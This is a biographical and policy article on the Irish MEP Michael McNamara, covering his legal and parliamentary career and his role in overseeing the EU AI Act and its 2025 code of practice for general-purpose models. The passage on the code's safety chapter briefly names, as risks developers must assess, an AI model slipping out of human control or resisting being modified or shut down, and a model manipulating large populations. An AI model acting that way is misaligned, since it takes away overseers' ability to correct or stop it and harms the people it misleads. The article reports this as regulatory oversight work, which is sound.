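# Michael McNamara, Irish barrister and MEP: his career and his work on the EU AI Act

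## Legal work and the Irish parliament, 1997 to 2024

Michael McNamara is an Irish barrister who has sat in the European Parliament as an independent since July 2024. He co-chairs the Parliament's working group on the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, and in 2026 he was one of two lead negotiators on the first amendment to the Act. He previously worked in human rights law and on elections abroad, and spent about nine years in the Irish parliament. Very little of this work involved technology.

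### Elections abroad and practice at the Bar

McNamara earned a law degree at University College Cork and worked from 1997 to 2000 at RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, on the programmes *Prime Time* and *Questions and Answers* and on election research. He turned down a staff job there because he wanted to work abroad, according to *Refugees voting leaves lasting memory for new TD*, a 2011 profile in The Clare Champion. He joined the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), an intergovernmental body of Western and former Soviet states, as an intern and stayed in its Warsaw office as a human rights officer from September 2000 to August 2004, working mostly on religious freedom. In the summer of 2001, when Macedonia seemed close to civil war, he trained mayors and security officials in the Geneva Conventions and took testimony from people whose relatives had disappeared.

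In August 2004 he joined an OSCE team supporting Afghanistan's presidential election, and he returned the following year to work for the United Nations on the parliamentary elections. Afghan law barred people with links to armed groups from standing, along with state employees above a certain rank and anyone who had committed humanitarian abuses. McNamara was the case-presenting officer for a quasi-judicial tribunal that examined complaints about candidates. In a 2025 interview with *The Bar Review*, the journal of The Bar of Ireland, he said officials would draft an order disqualifying a candidate, "and then a NATO general would arrive" to warn that the order would destabilise a region, and the candidate would stay on the ballot. Many teachers, he said, lost the right to run because the state employed them. He had told The Clare Champion in 2011 that men widely believed responsible for atrocities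 won seats and then voted themselves immunity. Both articles rest on his own recollection.

He then trained at the King's Inns in Dublin and became a barrister in October 2006. He took criminal and civil cases on the South Western Circuit. In Dublin he worked mainly on judicial reviews of immigration decisions, in which a court examines whether a public body has acted lawfully. His entry in the Bar of Ireland's directory, *Michael McNamara BL*, lists human rights as his specialisation.

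Little is on record about the cases he argued. The 2025 interview mentions two. In one he represented a family of Travellers, Ireland's traditionally nomadic minority, in the High Court and the Court of Appeal. Clare County Council wanted to remove the family from land it owned, and the High Court ordered them to take their caravans away before any full trial. On appeal the family argued that the caravans were a home under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and that Irish law allowed no proper test of whether removal was proportionate. The Court of Appeal rejected this in November 2020. According to UCC's *Clare County Council v Bernard McDonagh and Helen McDonagh* (2020), it held that the High Court had weighed the family's rights correctly and that trespassers could not defend a breach of planning law by calling the site their home. In January 2022 five Supreme Court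 judges unanimously ruled for the family. UCC's *Clare County Council v McDonagh & Anor [2022] IESC 2* (2022) attributes the reversal to the lower courts' failure to assess proportionality.

The other case dealt with people who repeatedly file complaints at employment tribunals, where filing is free. Máire Whelan (2025), the judge in *Morgan v The Labour Court & Ors*, counted more than fifty complaints, applications and appeals that a dismissed teacher had brought in various forums. In 2022 the High Court barred the teacher from starting new ones against her former employer or the education minister without permission. Irish courts had long made such orders, but this was the first to cover statutory tribunals, according to Irish Legal News' *Novel Isaac Wunder order restrains lay litigant from bringing proceedings*. Whelan's court upheld the order in January 2025. McNamara told The Bar of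 Ireland that he was involved in the case, but did not say for whom. In the same interview he complained that civil legal aid is underfunded and doesn't cover many rights that EU law guarantees.

### Labour TD for Clare

McNamara first stood for office in 2009, as an independent candidate for the European Parliament in the North West constituency, and won 2.57 per cent of the vote. In 2011 he ran for Labour in Clare for the Dáil, the lower house of the Irish parliament, whose members are called TDs (Teachtaí Dála).

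Ireland elects the Dáil by the single transferable vote. Each constituency has several seats, voters rank the candidates, and a candidate who reaches a quota wins a seat. The quota is the number of valid votes divided by one more than the number of seats, rounded down, plus one. Clare had four seats, so the quota was a little over a fifth of the vote, or about 11,600. McNamara received 8,572 first preferences, which Took and Donnelly (2025), in *Michael McNamara*, give as 0.74 of a quota, leaving him some 3,000 votes short. In each round of counting, officials transfer any surplus above a winner's quota to those voters' next choices. If there is no surplus to transfer, they eliminate the candidate in last place and transfer those ballots to the next preference. John Hillery of Fianna Fáil, who had received 6,015 first preferences, was eliminated on the ninth count, and McNamara took a seat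 on the eleventh. A candidate in his position needs second and third preferences from people who support somebody else, and a TD who can attract them has some chance of keeping a seat without a party.

Labour entered government in 2011 as the junior partner of Fine Gael. McNamara defied the party whip, which required Labour TDs to vote with their party, three times. A TD who "loses the whip" is no longer a member of the parliamentary party.

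In July 2013 the Dáil debated a bill to allow abortion where a pregnant woman's life was at risk. Opposition TDs proposed an amendment to extend it to fatal foetal abnormalities and inevitable miscarriages. McNamara, a Labour TD, voted for the amendment at about five in the morning, and it was defeated by 124 votes to 19. Colleagues in the chamber pleaded with him to change his vote before time ran out, but he did not. Labour's chief whip, Emmet Stagg, then announced that McNamara had pressed the wrong button and would keep the whip, as The Irish Times' *Labour TD 'mistakenly' votes against Government on abortion* reported. The newspaper said it was unclear why, if he had made a mistake, he had not changed his vote.

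McNamara gave a different explanation in The Clare Champion's *No issue with McNamara's deviation from party line*. He said he had not had time to see that the amendment might make the bill unconstitutional. If the president refers a bill to the Supreme Court under Article 26 of the constitution, the court upholds or strikes down the whole bill, so one doubtful clause could have caused all of it to fail. "So my vote was a mistake," he said. This implies that he meant to vote as he did but misjudged the law. He had argued for the substance of the amendment earlier in the debate. The State had told the European Court of Human Rights that a woman in this situation could have sought relief in the Irish courts, and he thought it hypocritical of the government to say now that it could not legislate for such cases. After the vote he still wanted the issue dealt with, but in another bill.

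The clash of April 2015 was over McNamara's own bill. Irish law barred members of the Garda Síochána (the national police) and the Defence Forces from joining trade unions, bargaining collectively or striking. Prison officers and firefighters had attended the last round of public pay talks, but the Garda and army associations were excluded. In his speech to the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2015), McNamara based his case on the European Social Charter, a treaty of the Council of Europe, on whose Parliamentary Assembly he then sat. In December 2013 the European Committee on Social Rights, which judges whether states comply with the charter, had found Ireland in breach. The committee accepted, by ten votes to one, that Ireland could stop police associations from becoming trade unions. But it found unanimously that they must be free to join a national union body and have proper access to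 pay talks, and by six votes to five it also found against the ban on police strikes.

McNamara's bill would have turned those findings into law. It would have given gardaí the right to strike, and soldiers the right to negotiate pay and affiliate to the Irish Congress of Trade Unions, but not to strike. He dismissed the government's phrase "non-binding ruling" as a false claim meant for a domestic audience, and accused successive governments of fighting human rights complaints on technicalities. The coalition opposed the bill, and it was defeated by 69 votes to 24 in the Oireachtas division on the *Industrial Relations (Members of the Garda Síochána and the Defence Forces) Bill* (2015). He voted for it against the whip, but Labour did not punish him. "It was his own bill and he can't be expected to vote against it," Stagg said in The Journal's *This TD voted against Labour... but he's staying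 in the party*.

Labour showed no such leniency a month later, over the sale of the State's 25.1 per cent stake in the airline Aer Lingus to IAG, the owner of British Airways. McNamara was one of eight Labour TDs who had set out conditions for a sale at the party's conference in February. Two days before the vote, Labour's press office issued a statement in all eight names supporting a revised offer. The office had not reached McNamara, and he distanced himself from it. A party source warned that it would be "three strikes and out", according to The Journal's *This TD WILL be expelled if he votes against Labour tomorrow* (2015).

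On 28 May 2015 the Dáil approved the sale of the State's stake in Aer Lingus by 74 votes to 51, and McNamara was the only government TD to vote against. He told the Dáil that air links, especially Shannon airport's links to the United States, were the key to development in the mid-west, and that he did not trust the guarantees. The deal gave the finance minister a veto over any sale of the airline's landing slots at Heathrow. McNamara recalled that the State had kept a similar special share when it privatised the sugar company Greencore, and that a European Court of Justice ruling had cast doubt on that arrangement a few years later. The Irish Times reported that his colleague Brendan Ryan replied that Aer Lingus was already a private company with the State as one shareholder, and that without the deal the State could not stop it disposing of the slots. Ryan had the stronger argument that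 the deal improved on the existing position, but his reply did not settle McNamara's concern about whether the veto would survive a challenge under EU law.

McNamara automatically lost the whip, the sixth Labour TD to do so by voting against that government, according to The Irish Times' *Michael McNamara set to rejoin Labour Party*. He immediately said he still wanted to be a Labour candidate. The parliamentary party took him back on 17 September 2015. He promised to make reform of Dáil procedure his priority, in a statement carried by Newstalk's *TD Michael McNamara allowed to rejoin Labour's parliamentary party* (2015). At the general election of February 2016, his first-preference vote fell to 4,472 and he lost his seat.

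McNamara left Labour for good in 2019. He had sought the party's nomination for the European election in Ireland South, but it went to the trade union leader Sheila Nunan. Business Post's *'The Labour Party is irrelevant,' blasts former TD McNamara as he resigns* reported that, on resigning, he called the party "irrelevant" and accused its leader, Brendan Howlin, of undermining him. In February 2020 he won back a seat in Clare as an independent, on the tenth count, with 7,332 first-preference votes.

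### Independent TD and committee chair

Three months into the new Dáil, McNamara took on his most prominent job in Irish politics, chairing a special committee on the State's response to Covid-19. The Dáil set up the committee on 6 May 2020 to take evidence, and he chaired it from 12 May until it dissolved on 8 October. It had 19 members from all parties and groupings and held 29 meetings. It produced three reports, on enterprise, nursing homes, and testing and tracing, and a final one with recommendations. McNamara later told the Dáil that the committee could question witnesses and recommend changes, but was not there to find anyone at fault or to look in detail into individual deaths.

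The committee spent more time on nursing homes than on any other subject. In all, 985 residents had died after catching the virus, 56 per cent of all Covid-19 deaths, and the committee wrote that it "was unable to get satisfactory answers" as to why, as quoted in Business Post's *Nursing homes report fails to find answers*. It did conclude that health authorities had focused too much on preparing acute hospitals in February and March and that the State had "failed to recognise the level of risk" in the homes, according to RTÉ's *Committee on Covid-19 recommends inquiry into nursing home deaths*. It asked for a public inquiry into each of these deaths, test results within 24 hours, statutory sick pay for low-paid workers and an inquiry into meat plants, where the virus had spread quickly.

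McNamara presented the report to the Dáil in November 2020, in the debate published as the Oireachtas' *Special Committee on Covid-19 Response Final Report* (2020). He said that the State had not succeeded on contact tracing, which the committee had raised as a concern as early as July, and that Ireland had "a sort of light touch regime" for meat plants. He also pressed for the data and modelling code behind the National Public Health Emergency Team's advice to be published and peer reviewed, because peer review was "the essence of science". The committee wanted a review of privatisation in the nursing home sector, but he told the Dáil that it had looked for a higher death rate in private nursing homes and found none. He added that any inquiry should judge decisions by what people knew, or ought to have known, when they made them. The health minister, Stephen Donnelly, replied that the number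 of contact tracers had grown two and a half to three times since mid-September. He also said that the bereaved deserved answers and that he was still considering how best to provide them.

The demand for the modelling code is about the closest McNamara's Dáil record comes to the questions that AI regulation raises. The main subjects of his written questions are Covid-19, departmental data, school transport, international protection and passport services, according to *Michael McNamara TD* on KildareStreet, a website that tracks the Irish parliament. In 2015 he sponsored a bill on access to public services and banking "other than by Electronic Means", which his official Oireachtas member page, *Michael McNamara*, lists at First Stage, the formal introduction of a bill.

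In February 2024 he joined Lawyers for No, a group of about ten barristers who opposed two proposed changes to the constitution. One would have extended the constitutional family beyond marriage to "other durable relationships". The other would have replaced an article on women's work in the home with a promise that the State would "strive" to support family carers. The group's main legal objection was that the changes would create uncertainty. In The Irish Times' *Lawyers group urge No vote in family and care referendums* (2024), Senator Michael McDowell argued that judges would have to define "durable" case by case because the government had refused to let the Oireachtas define it. McNamara asked whether people would end up "presenting Christmas cards in the Supreme Court" to get the State to recognise their situation, according to The Journal's *Lawyers for No group label referendum proposal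 as 'unclear' and 'toothless'*. The government parties, Sinn Féin and his former party, Labour, all campaigned for a Yes vote. On 8 March voters rejected both amendments.

McNamara's last post in the Dáil was as chair of a joint committee of both houses that had to give a reasoned response to each of the 36 recommendations of a citizens' assembly on drug use. He chaired its first public meeting on 13 June 2024, and under him it heard from foreign experts on decriminalisation. Ahead of one session he noted, in a statement from the Oireachtas (2024), that 66 jurisdictions in 40 countries had adopted some form of decriminalisation. He had scheduled a deputy chief constable to discuss British Columbia's model on 9 July. He gave up his Dáil seat that month for the European Parliament. The committee's interim report of October 2024, when Gino Kenny was chair, backed decriminalising drug possession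 for personal use. A successor committee under Gary Gannon recommended in June 2026 that the Oireachtas repeal the offence itself, according to the Oireachtas' *Joint Committee on Drugs Use publishes Final Report* (2026).

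## Election to the European Parliament and appointment to the AI Act working group, 2024

### The campaign and the count in Ireland South

McNamara stood for the European Parliament in June 2024 as an independent in Ireland South, a five-seat constituency of ten counties stretching from Clare to Wicklow. He began by arguing, in The Clare Champion's *McNamara confirms European election bid*, that Irish voters had kept an opt-out from EU measures on justice and immigration and that the government was now "intent on ceding these key areas of national sovereignty to Brussels". He named agriculture and renewable energy as his key issues, according to RTÉ's *Independent TD Michael McNamara to run for European elections*. He also wanted price transparency in the food chain, support for Shannon and other regional airports, and EU money to turn the upper floors of commercial buildings into homes.

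McNamara told the Irish Farmers Journal that any environmental limits on farmers should come with funding. He cited a scheme in Clare and Limerick that paid farmers for restrictions protecting the hen harrier, a bird of prey, until the government ended it. He wanted the Common Agricultural Policy, the EU's farm subsidy system, to go back to paying for food production, with separate money for the environment. When The Journal asked candidates for the EU's most important issue, he chose peace. He wrote on his candidate page, *Michael McNamara*, that "Wars end through negotiation, very rarely through unconditional surrender."

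He did not mention AI in his launch statement, the farming interview or the questionnaire, although the Parliament had approved the AI Act that March.

At the election on 7 June he received 56,339 first preferences, which was 8.2 per cent of the valid vote and just under half the quota of 114,761. Only Seán Kelly of Fine Gael and Billy Kelleher of Fianna Fáil had more, but three other candidates were within 6,000 votes of him. He gained another 36,532 votes in transfers over twenty counts. The largest transfer, 8,132 votes, came from Derek Blighe of Ireland First, an anti-immigration party. Another 6,690 came from Eddie Punch of Independent Ireland, a new party whose support McNamara had said he would welcome, and 5,329 from the outgoing Green MEP, Grace O'Sullivan.

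McNamara finished with 92,871 votes, about 22,000 short of the quota. The elimination of Mick Wallace, an outgoing MEP, left three candidates for the last three seats, so McNamara, Cynthia Ní Mhurchú of Fianna Fáil and Kathleen Funchion of Sinn Féin were all elected without reaching the quota. McNamara was Clare's first MEP in 30 years, according to Clare FM's *Clare’s Michael McNamara Elected To The European Parliament*.

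### Renew Europe and the votes on von der Leyen

An MEP can sit outside the Parliament's political groups, but the groups share out most committee seats, lead roles on bills and speaking time. Before the election McNamara told The Journal he would contact several groups to see which was closest to his priorities and where he could have "the largest impact". Agence Europe's *Michael McNamara joins Renew Europe group in European Parliament* (2024) reported on 1 July that he was about to join Renew Europe, the liberal and centrist group, as its 76th member. Renew Europe (2024) announced his arrival the next day. He does not seem to have explained his choice beyond his comments to The Journal.

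Renew and its new Irish members both had something to gain. Renew had lost around 20 seats in the election, according to RTÉ. Ciarán Mullooly of Independent Ireland, one of the new members, told RTÉ he expected to speak for his European party on farming and to get a substitute's place on a second committee. With Fianna Fáil's four MEPs, Mullooly and McNamara, Renew had six of Ireland's 14 seats.

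The group's leaders backed a second term for Ursula von der Leyen as president of the European Commission, the EU's executive. She won on 18 July by 401 votes to 284, but Clare FM reported that McNamara had not supported her. The ballot was secret, so no roll call shows whether he voted against her or cast a blank vote. Two days before the vote, The Irish Times (2024) had reported that none of the group's other Irish members, all from Fianna Fáil, intended to vote for her. Kelleher's objections included her stance on Israel's invasion of Gaza.

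In November, MEPs approved the full Commission in a public vote by 370 to 282, with 36 abstentions. This time, Fianna Fáil's members voted in favour. The new Commission included Michael McGrath, a former minister from their party. The Journal's *Von der Leyen's new EU Commission gets green light from MEPs* (2024) recorded that McNamara and Mullooly abstained. The Clare Echo reported that Ní Mhurchú accused them of "playing petty politics" when Ireland needed a working Commission.

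McNamara had also written to von der Leyen about the EU's trade agreement with Mercosur, the South American bloc. He wanted her to rule out splitting off the trade part, which the EU could then conclude without the consent of national parliaments. He called such a split "profoundly undemocratic". The newspaper did not say whether this was why he abstained. Renew gave him his AI post in October, between the two votes, so his refusal to back von der Leyen in July evidently did not do him much harm with the group.

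He became a full member of LIBE, the committee on civil liberties, justice and home affairs, and a substitute on ITRE, the committee on industry, research and energy. A substitute can take part in committee work but votes only in place of an absent full member. Energy had been one of his campaign themes. LIBE suited his background as a human rights lawyer and led him into AI policy. Renew's profile page, *MCNAMARA Michael*, also lists him as a substitute in the joint assembly of EU and British parliamentarians and as vice-chair of the delegation for relations with South Asia. His byline in *Ireland's digital moment* (McNamara, 2026) shows that he was still vice-chair in July 2026.

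### The AI Act as passed in 2024

Negotiators had settled the text of the AI Act before McNamara won his seat. The Act is dated 13 June 2024, the day the count ended in Ireland South. *Member of the European Parliament Michael McNamara* (Bose, 2025), an Indian press report, nonetheless credits him with helping to make the Act a reality.

The Act regulates AI systems mainly by their use and has four levels of risk. It bans practices at the highest level, such as social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and treats them worse for it in unrelated matters. The 2024 text banned eight practices, and the European Commission's *AI Act* now lists nine because of a later amendment.

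High-risk systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties. They include software that sorts CVs for employers, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. The supplier must assess the system's risks, check the quality of the data behind it, keep technical records and design it so that a person can oversee it. Employers and banks that use such a system also have duties, including monitoring how it works. At the next level down, the main duty is openness. A chatbot's users must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it. The Act adds no specific duties for the lowest level, which covers most AI, including spam filters.

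This scheme doesn't fit general-purpose AI models very well. The model behind ChatGPT can help to write a poem or screen job applicants, and its developer cannot know every use in advance. The Act therefore places separate duties on the developers of such models, whatever the eventual use. They must document how a model works for the companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm to safety, rights or society, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In autumn 2024, independent experts began drafting a voluntary code of practice to explain how developers could comply.

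Enforcement is divided in a similar way. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products are safe, supervise most AI systems in their own countries. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees AI used by the EU's own institutions. Its head, Wiewiórowski (2026), discussed this role in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, an address to the working group that McNamara co-chairs.

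Brando Benifei, the Italian social democrat who co-led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, acknowledged in April 2026 that leaving so much to national authorities has drawbacks. *Échange interparlementaire* (Keuten, 2026), a report to the Belgian parliament, records his warning that uneven resources and fragmented enforcement had already caused trouble under the EU's data protection law. He said negotiators had given the AI Office responsibility for general-purpose models to avoid this kind of fragmentation. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had named their central contact authority. Germany and Lithuania had put a single authority in charge, while Ireland and Spain were dividing the work among several regulators under one coordinator.

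The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties were to start in stages. The bans applied from February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need safety approval under other EU laws were due to apply from August 2027. The EU moved the high-risk dates in 2026, before the first one arrived.

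### The working group

The European Parliament usually has little involvement in a law after passing it, but in July 2024 two of its committees decided to monitor the AI Act more closely through a joint working group. They were concerned about how openly the Commission was staffing the AI Office and how far it would involve civil society, according to CADE's *European Parliament forms joint working group to monitor AI Act implementation*.

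The two committees were LIBE and IMCO, the committee on the internal market and consumer protection. The Act deals with both product safety and fundamental rights, and several committees wanted to lead on it when the Commission proposed it in 2021. Kroet (2024) reports in *European Parliament's legal committee seeks involvement in AI group* that the dispute ended with LIBE and IMCO sharing the work. Each supplied a rapporteur, the MEP who leads on a bill and negotiates it for the Parliament. IMCO's was Benifei, and LIBE's was Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian member of Renew.

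Rapporteurs had chaired the earlier groups that monitored the EU's laws on digital services and digital markets. Under that model, Benifei and Tudorache would have co-chaired the AI group, but Tudorache had left the Parliament at the election, so Renew had to find someone else from LIBE. On 14 October, *European Parliament's civil liberty committee clears AI working group* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that Sophie Wilmès, a former prime minister of Belgium, was the favourite. Two days later, *Michael McNamara appointed co-chair of European Parliament's AI working group* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that Renew had chosen McNamara at an internal meeting.

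McNamara's co-chair, Benifei, had spent years on the Act and knew which compromises lay behind its wording. When they began, McNamara had been an MEP for three months and had no public record on AI, but he also had no compromises of his own to defend. Duball reports in *Irish MEP McNamara tapped AI Omnibus rapporteur* that at a conference in 2025 McNamara called the Act "very far from perfect", though a welcome attempt to govern AI.

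He has said little about why he took the job. In a statement carried by The Clare Echo, he said he was honoured, that AI could bring great advances in healthcare and the life sciences, and that it was vital to monitor the technology closely and prevent its abuse. He described the task as making sure the Commission was "doing what was envisaged when the Act was passed". In Delhi in February 2025, he came a little closer to explaining why he wanted the post. Bose reported him saying that AI was already influencing "who gets hired, who gets policed". He argued that governing AI therefore meant dealing with how it might change the way people think and make decisions. He also defended the Act as a way to build confidence among Europeans, who he said had been reluctant to use AI.

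The group first met on 24 October 2024 and now meets every month. It includes members of LIBE and IMCO, some of whom had negotiated the Act, and MEPs from the committees on legal affairs, industry and culture. McNamara told national parliamentarians in April 2026 that the group had heard from the AI Office, the drafters of codes of practice, data protection authorities, standards bodies, industry, consumer representatives and civil society, as Keuten reported. Most meetings are closed to the public, but the co-chairs report to their committees in sessions that anyone can watch. The European Parliament keeps a list of the recordings.

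The group can question officials and publicise problems, but it cannot amend the Act, fine a company or instruct the Commission. The Covid-19 committee that McNamara had chaired in Dublin had similar limits. The group's influence depends partly on what the full Parliament can do. The Act lets the Commission adjust certain provisions through delegated acts, for example by adding uses to the high-risk list, and the Parliament can veto these. It cannot veto implementing acts, which set out the practical details of how the law applies, and can only object that the Commission has exceeded its powers. After the group's first meeting, Electron Libre reported that it was unclear how far MEPs meant to influence the implementing acts then in preparation.

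In January 2025 Benifei gave IMCO an early account of how the Act was working. Agence Europe's *European Parliament’s monitoring groups note lack of transparency and resources* lists a lack of transparency and resources among the criticisms.

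## The code of practice for general-purpose AI models, 2025

### Purpose and drafting

On 14 November 2024, three weeks after the working group first met, the European Commission published the first draft of a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament AI Act working group co-chairs endorsed general-purpose AI code*. The AI Act states the duties of these models' developers in broad terms, and the code adds detail, such as what their copyright policies must contain. Developers can choose whether to sign it. Those that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, and the Commission promises them less paperwork and more legal certainty. Those that don't sign have the same legal duties but must prove compliance some other way. Even for signatories, following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance,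 as Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the chapter on safety and security.

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, rights holders and civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The experts included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch MEP. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the final text, which followed three drafts, came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the developers' duties took effect.

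The politics had changed since the Parliament passed the Act. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) point out in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing from the Parliament's research service, that the experts had to turn the law into detailed technical rules while the Commission was promising to cut red tape. Among the groups the experts consulted, rights holders asked for strict technical limits on the use of their works in training, while AI developers asked for more freedom.

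Two lobbying watchdogs, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, concluded in April 2025 that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and had weakened the rules on advanced AI. They relied on interviews and lobbying papers, Euronews (2025) reported. Reporters Without Borders left the consultation the same month. The working group also had objections. On 17 February Benifei told IMCO that he still had "serious concerns" about the second draft, according to Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align*. He doubted that it would make training data transparent enough, or give companies that build on a model enough access to that information.

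### What the code asks of developers

The final code contains 40 measures in three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter is only for developers of the most powerful ones.

Under the transparency chapter, a developer fills in a standard form about a model's design, training data, energy use and intended uses. It keeps the form up to date, stores it for at least ten years and gives it to the AI Office on request. Companies that build on the model can also ask for information and should normally receive it within 14 days. The code encourages developers to publish the form but does not require this, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Free, open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk.

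The copyright chapter deals mainly with crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training. Signatories' crawlers must not bypass paywalls and must obey robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a website's owner wants crawlers to leave alone. Signatories must also take technical steps to stop their models reproducing protected works, and provide a contact point for complaints from rights holders. Robots.txt was not designed for reserving copyright, and rights holders consider it too limited, but they have not agreed on a replacement, as Marcelin and Apraxine note.

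The safety and security chapter is much longer. A developer starts by writing a framework that explains how it will assess and reduce the systemic risks of its models. For each model it must then assess at least four dangers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

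For each danger, the developer defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and adds a safety margin in case the tests have missed something. It may release the model or continue developing it only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment. The developer sets its own standard of acceptable risk but must justify it to the AI Office.

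Signatories must also protect their models from theft, including by a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. A model less capable than one anybody can already download is exempt. Signatories should send the AI Office a report with the test results and their reasons for going ahead by the time of release. The Office can let a developer acting in good faith send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 working days late. After release, independent evaluators normally get free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

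If a model contributes to a serious incident, the deadline for an initial report depends on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It has 15 days for serious harm to someone's health or an infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights.

### The letter of March 2025

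The hardest argument over the safety chapter was about discrimination, disinformation and other risks to rights and democracy. Meyer (2025) compared the drafts in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*. In the first, developers were to treat large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk. The second replaced this with large-scale manipulation that threatened fundamental rights or democratic values. In both, developers were also to consider large-scale discrimination. The third draft, published on 11 March 2025, moved these risks to a list "for potential consideration", and the official summary of the changes described them as risks that developers "may choose to assess".

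Seven MEPs who had negotiated the AI Act sent a letter of protest to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (De La Feld, 2025) dates the letter to 25 March. Benifei was the first signatory, and Carme Artigas, who had led the negotiations for the Spanish presidency of the Council, also signed. McNamara had not been an MEP during those negotiations, and press reports of the letter do not name him.

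The signatories argued that a code of practice could not change what the legislators had agreed. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers negative effects on "fundamental rights, or the society as a whole", and Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce such risks. The signatories called making part of that duty optional "dangerous, undemocratic" and a source of legal uncertainty. They warned that developers of leading models could do damage by adopting extreme political positions or helping foreign powers interfere in elections. They asked Virkkunen to reject the code if necessary, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

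Benifei thought American pressure might have influenced the draft. He told Meyer it would be "very naive" to think that concessions on the code could satisfy the Trump administration. But he had just met the AI Office's staff and expected them to change the text.

The final code gave the MEPs part of what they wanted. Developers must consider discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and democratic processes when they list possible risks. They then decide which of the listed risks are systemic, and only those need the full assessment. Every developer must assess the four specified dangers regardless. Manipulation is one of them, which covers some of the MEPs' fears about elections, but discrimination is not. A developer could therefore list discrimination, conclude that it is not a systemic risk and do nothing more about it under the code.

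The experts had some legal basis for this, because the Act also says that a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can produce discriminatory results. But the same definition expressly includes fundamental rights, so the MEPs had good reason to object to a draft that made assessing risks to them optional.

### Objection and endorsement in July 2025

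McNamara did sign the next protest, along with Benifei, the German MEPs Axel Voss and Sergey Lagodinsky, and Kim van Sparrentak of the Netherlands, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The signatories objected that the Commission had allowed late changes that removed "public transparency" provisions and weakened the rules on assessing and reducing risk. They also complained that the Parliament had not been consulted on the changes, while most AI developers had reportedly received the full final draft.

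The published code supports at least some of the first complaint. Signatories must publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The law firm Paul, Weiss found that the final version also cut detail on what a risk framework should contain and relied more on general principles.

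On 16 July McNamara and Benifei issued a statement welcoming the code. They called it a "compromise that retains core protections", according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice* (2025). They acknowledged the lobbying and geopolitical pressure on the drafting but said the code balanced the concerns of industry and civil society, particularly on transparency, risk monitoring and fundamental rights. They urged every developer of general-purpose models to sign and apply the whole code. According to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025), they said the code's success would depend on the AI Office's ability to monitor how companies applied it and to act where necessary.

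The MEPs protested before the code was published. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*, quoted their complaints from written questions to the Commission on 9 July, the day before publication and a week before the co-chairs' statement. Andrews mentions the protest in an article about the code's publication, which could wrongly suggest that the MEPs were reacting to the published text.

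McNamara could, without contradicting himself, object to the late changes and still want companies to sign the final code. The Parliament had no vote on the code, and once the Commission had published it, criticism from the co-chairs would have given reluctant companies another reason not to sign. His statements about the code's quality are harder to reconcile, because on 9 July he complained that the Commission had weakened transparency and risk assessment, and on 16 July he praised the balance the code had struck on transparency and risk monitoring. The praise was probably tactical, since a weakened code with many signatories may have seemed better to him than one that companies ignored.

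### Which companies signed

Technology companies objected that the code demanded too much. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, called the safety measures "overly prescriptive and disproportionate" and objected in particular to external evaluations. It argued that the copyright chapter went beyond the Act by requiring a complaints procedure and placing special requirements on search engines. It also argued that signatories would be worse off than companies that didn't sign. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft and Adobe among others, was more positive, welcoming better protection for trade secrets and a closer match with the Act, but it wanted more time to comply, according to Stieffatre, in *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*.

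CCIA Europe was right that parts of the code are more specific than the law. The Act requires a copyright policy but does not mention a complaints procedure, and Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models without explicitly requiring outsiders to take part. The code was meant to supply such detail, though, and a developer that finds it excessive can decline to sign and show compliance by other means.

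On 18 July, two days after the co-chairs' appeal, Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would not sign. He said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act (Kroet, 2025). Google signed, but warned in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Act and the code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

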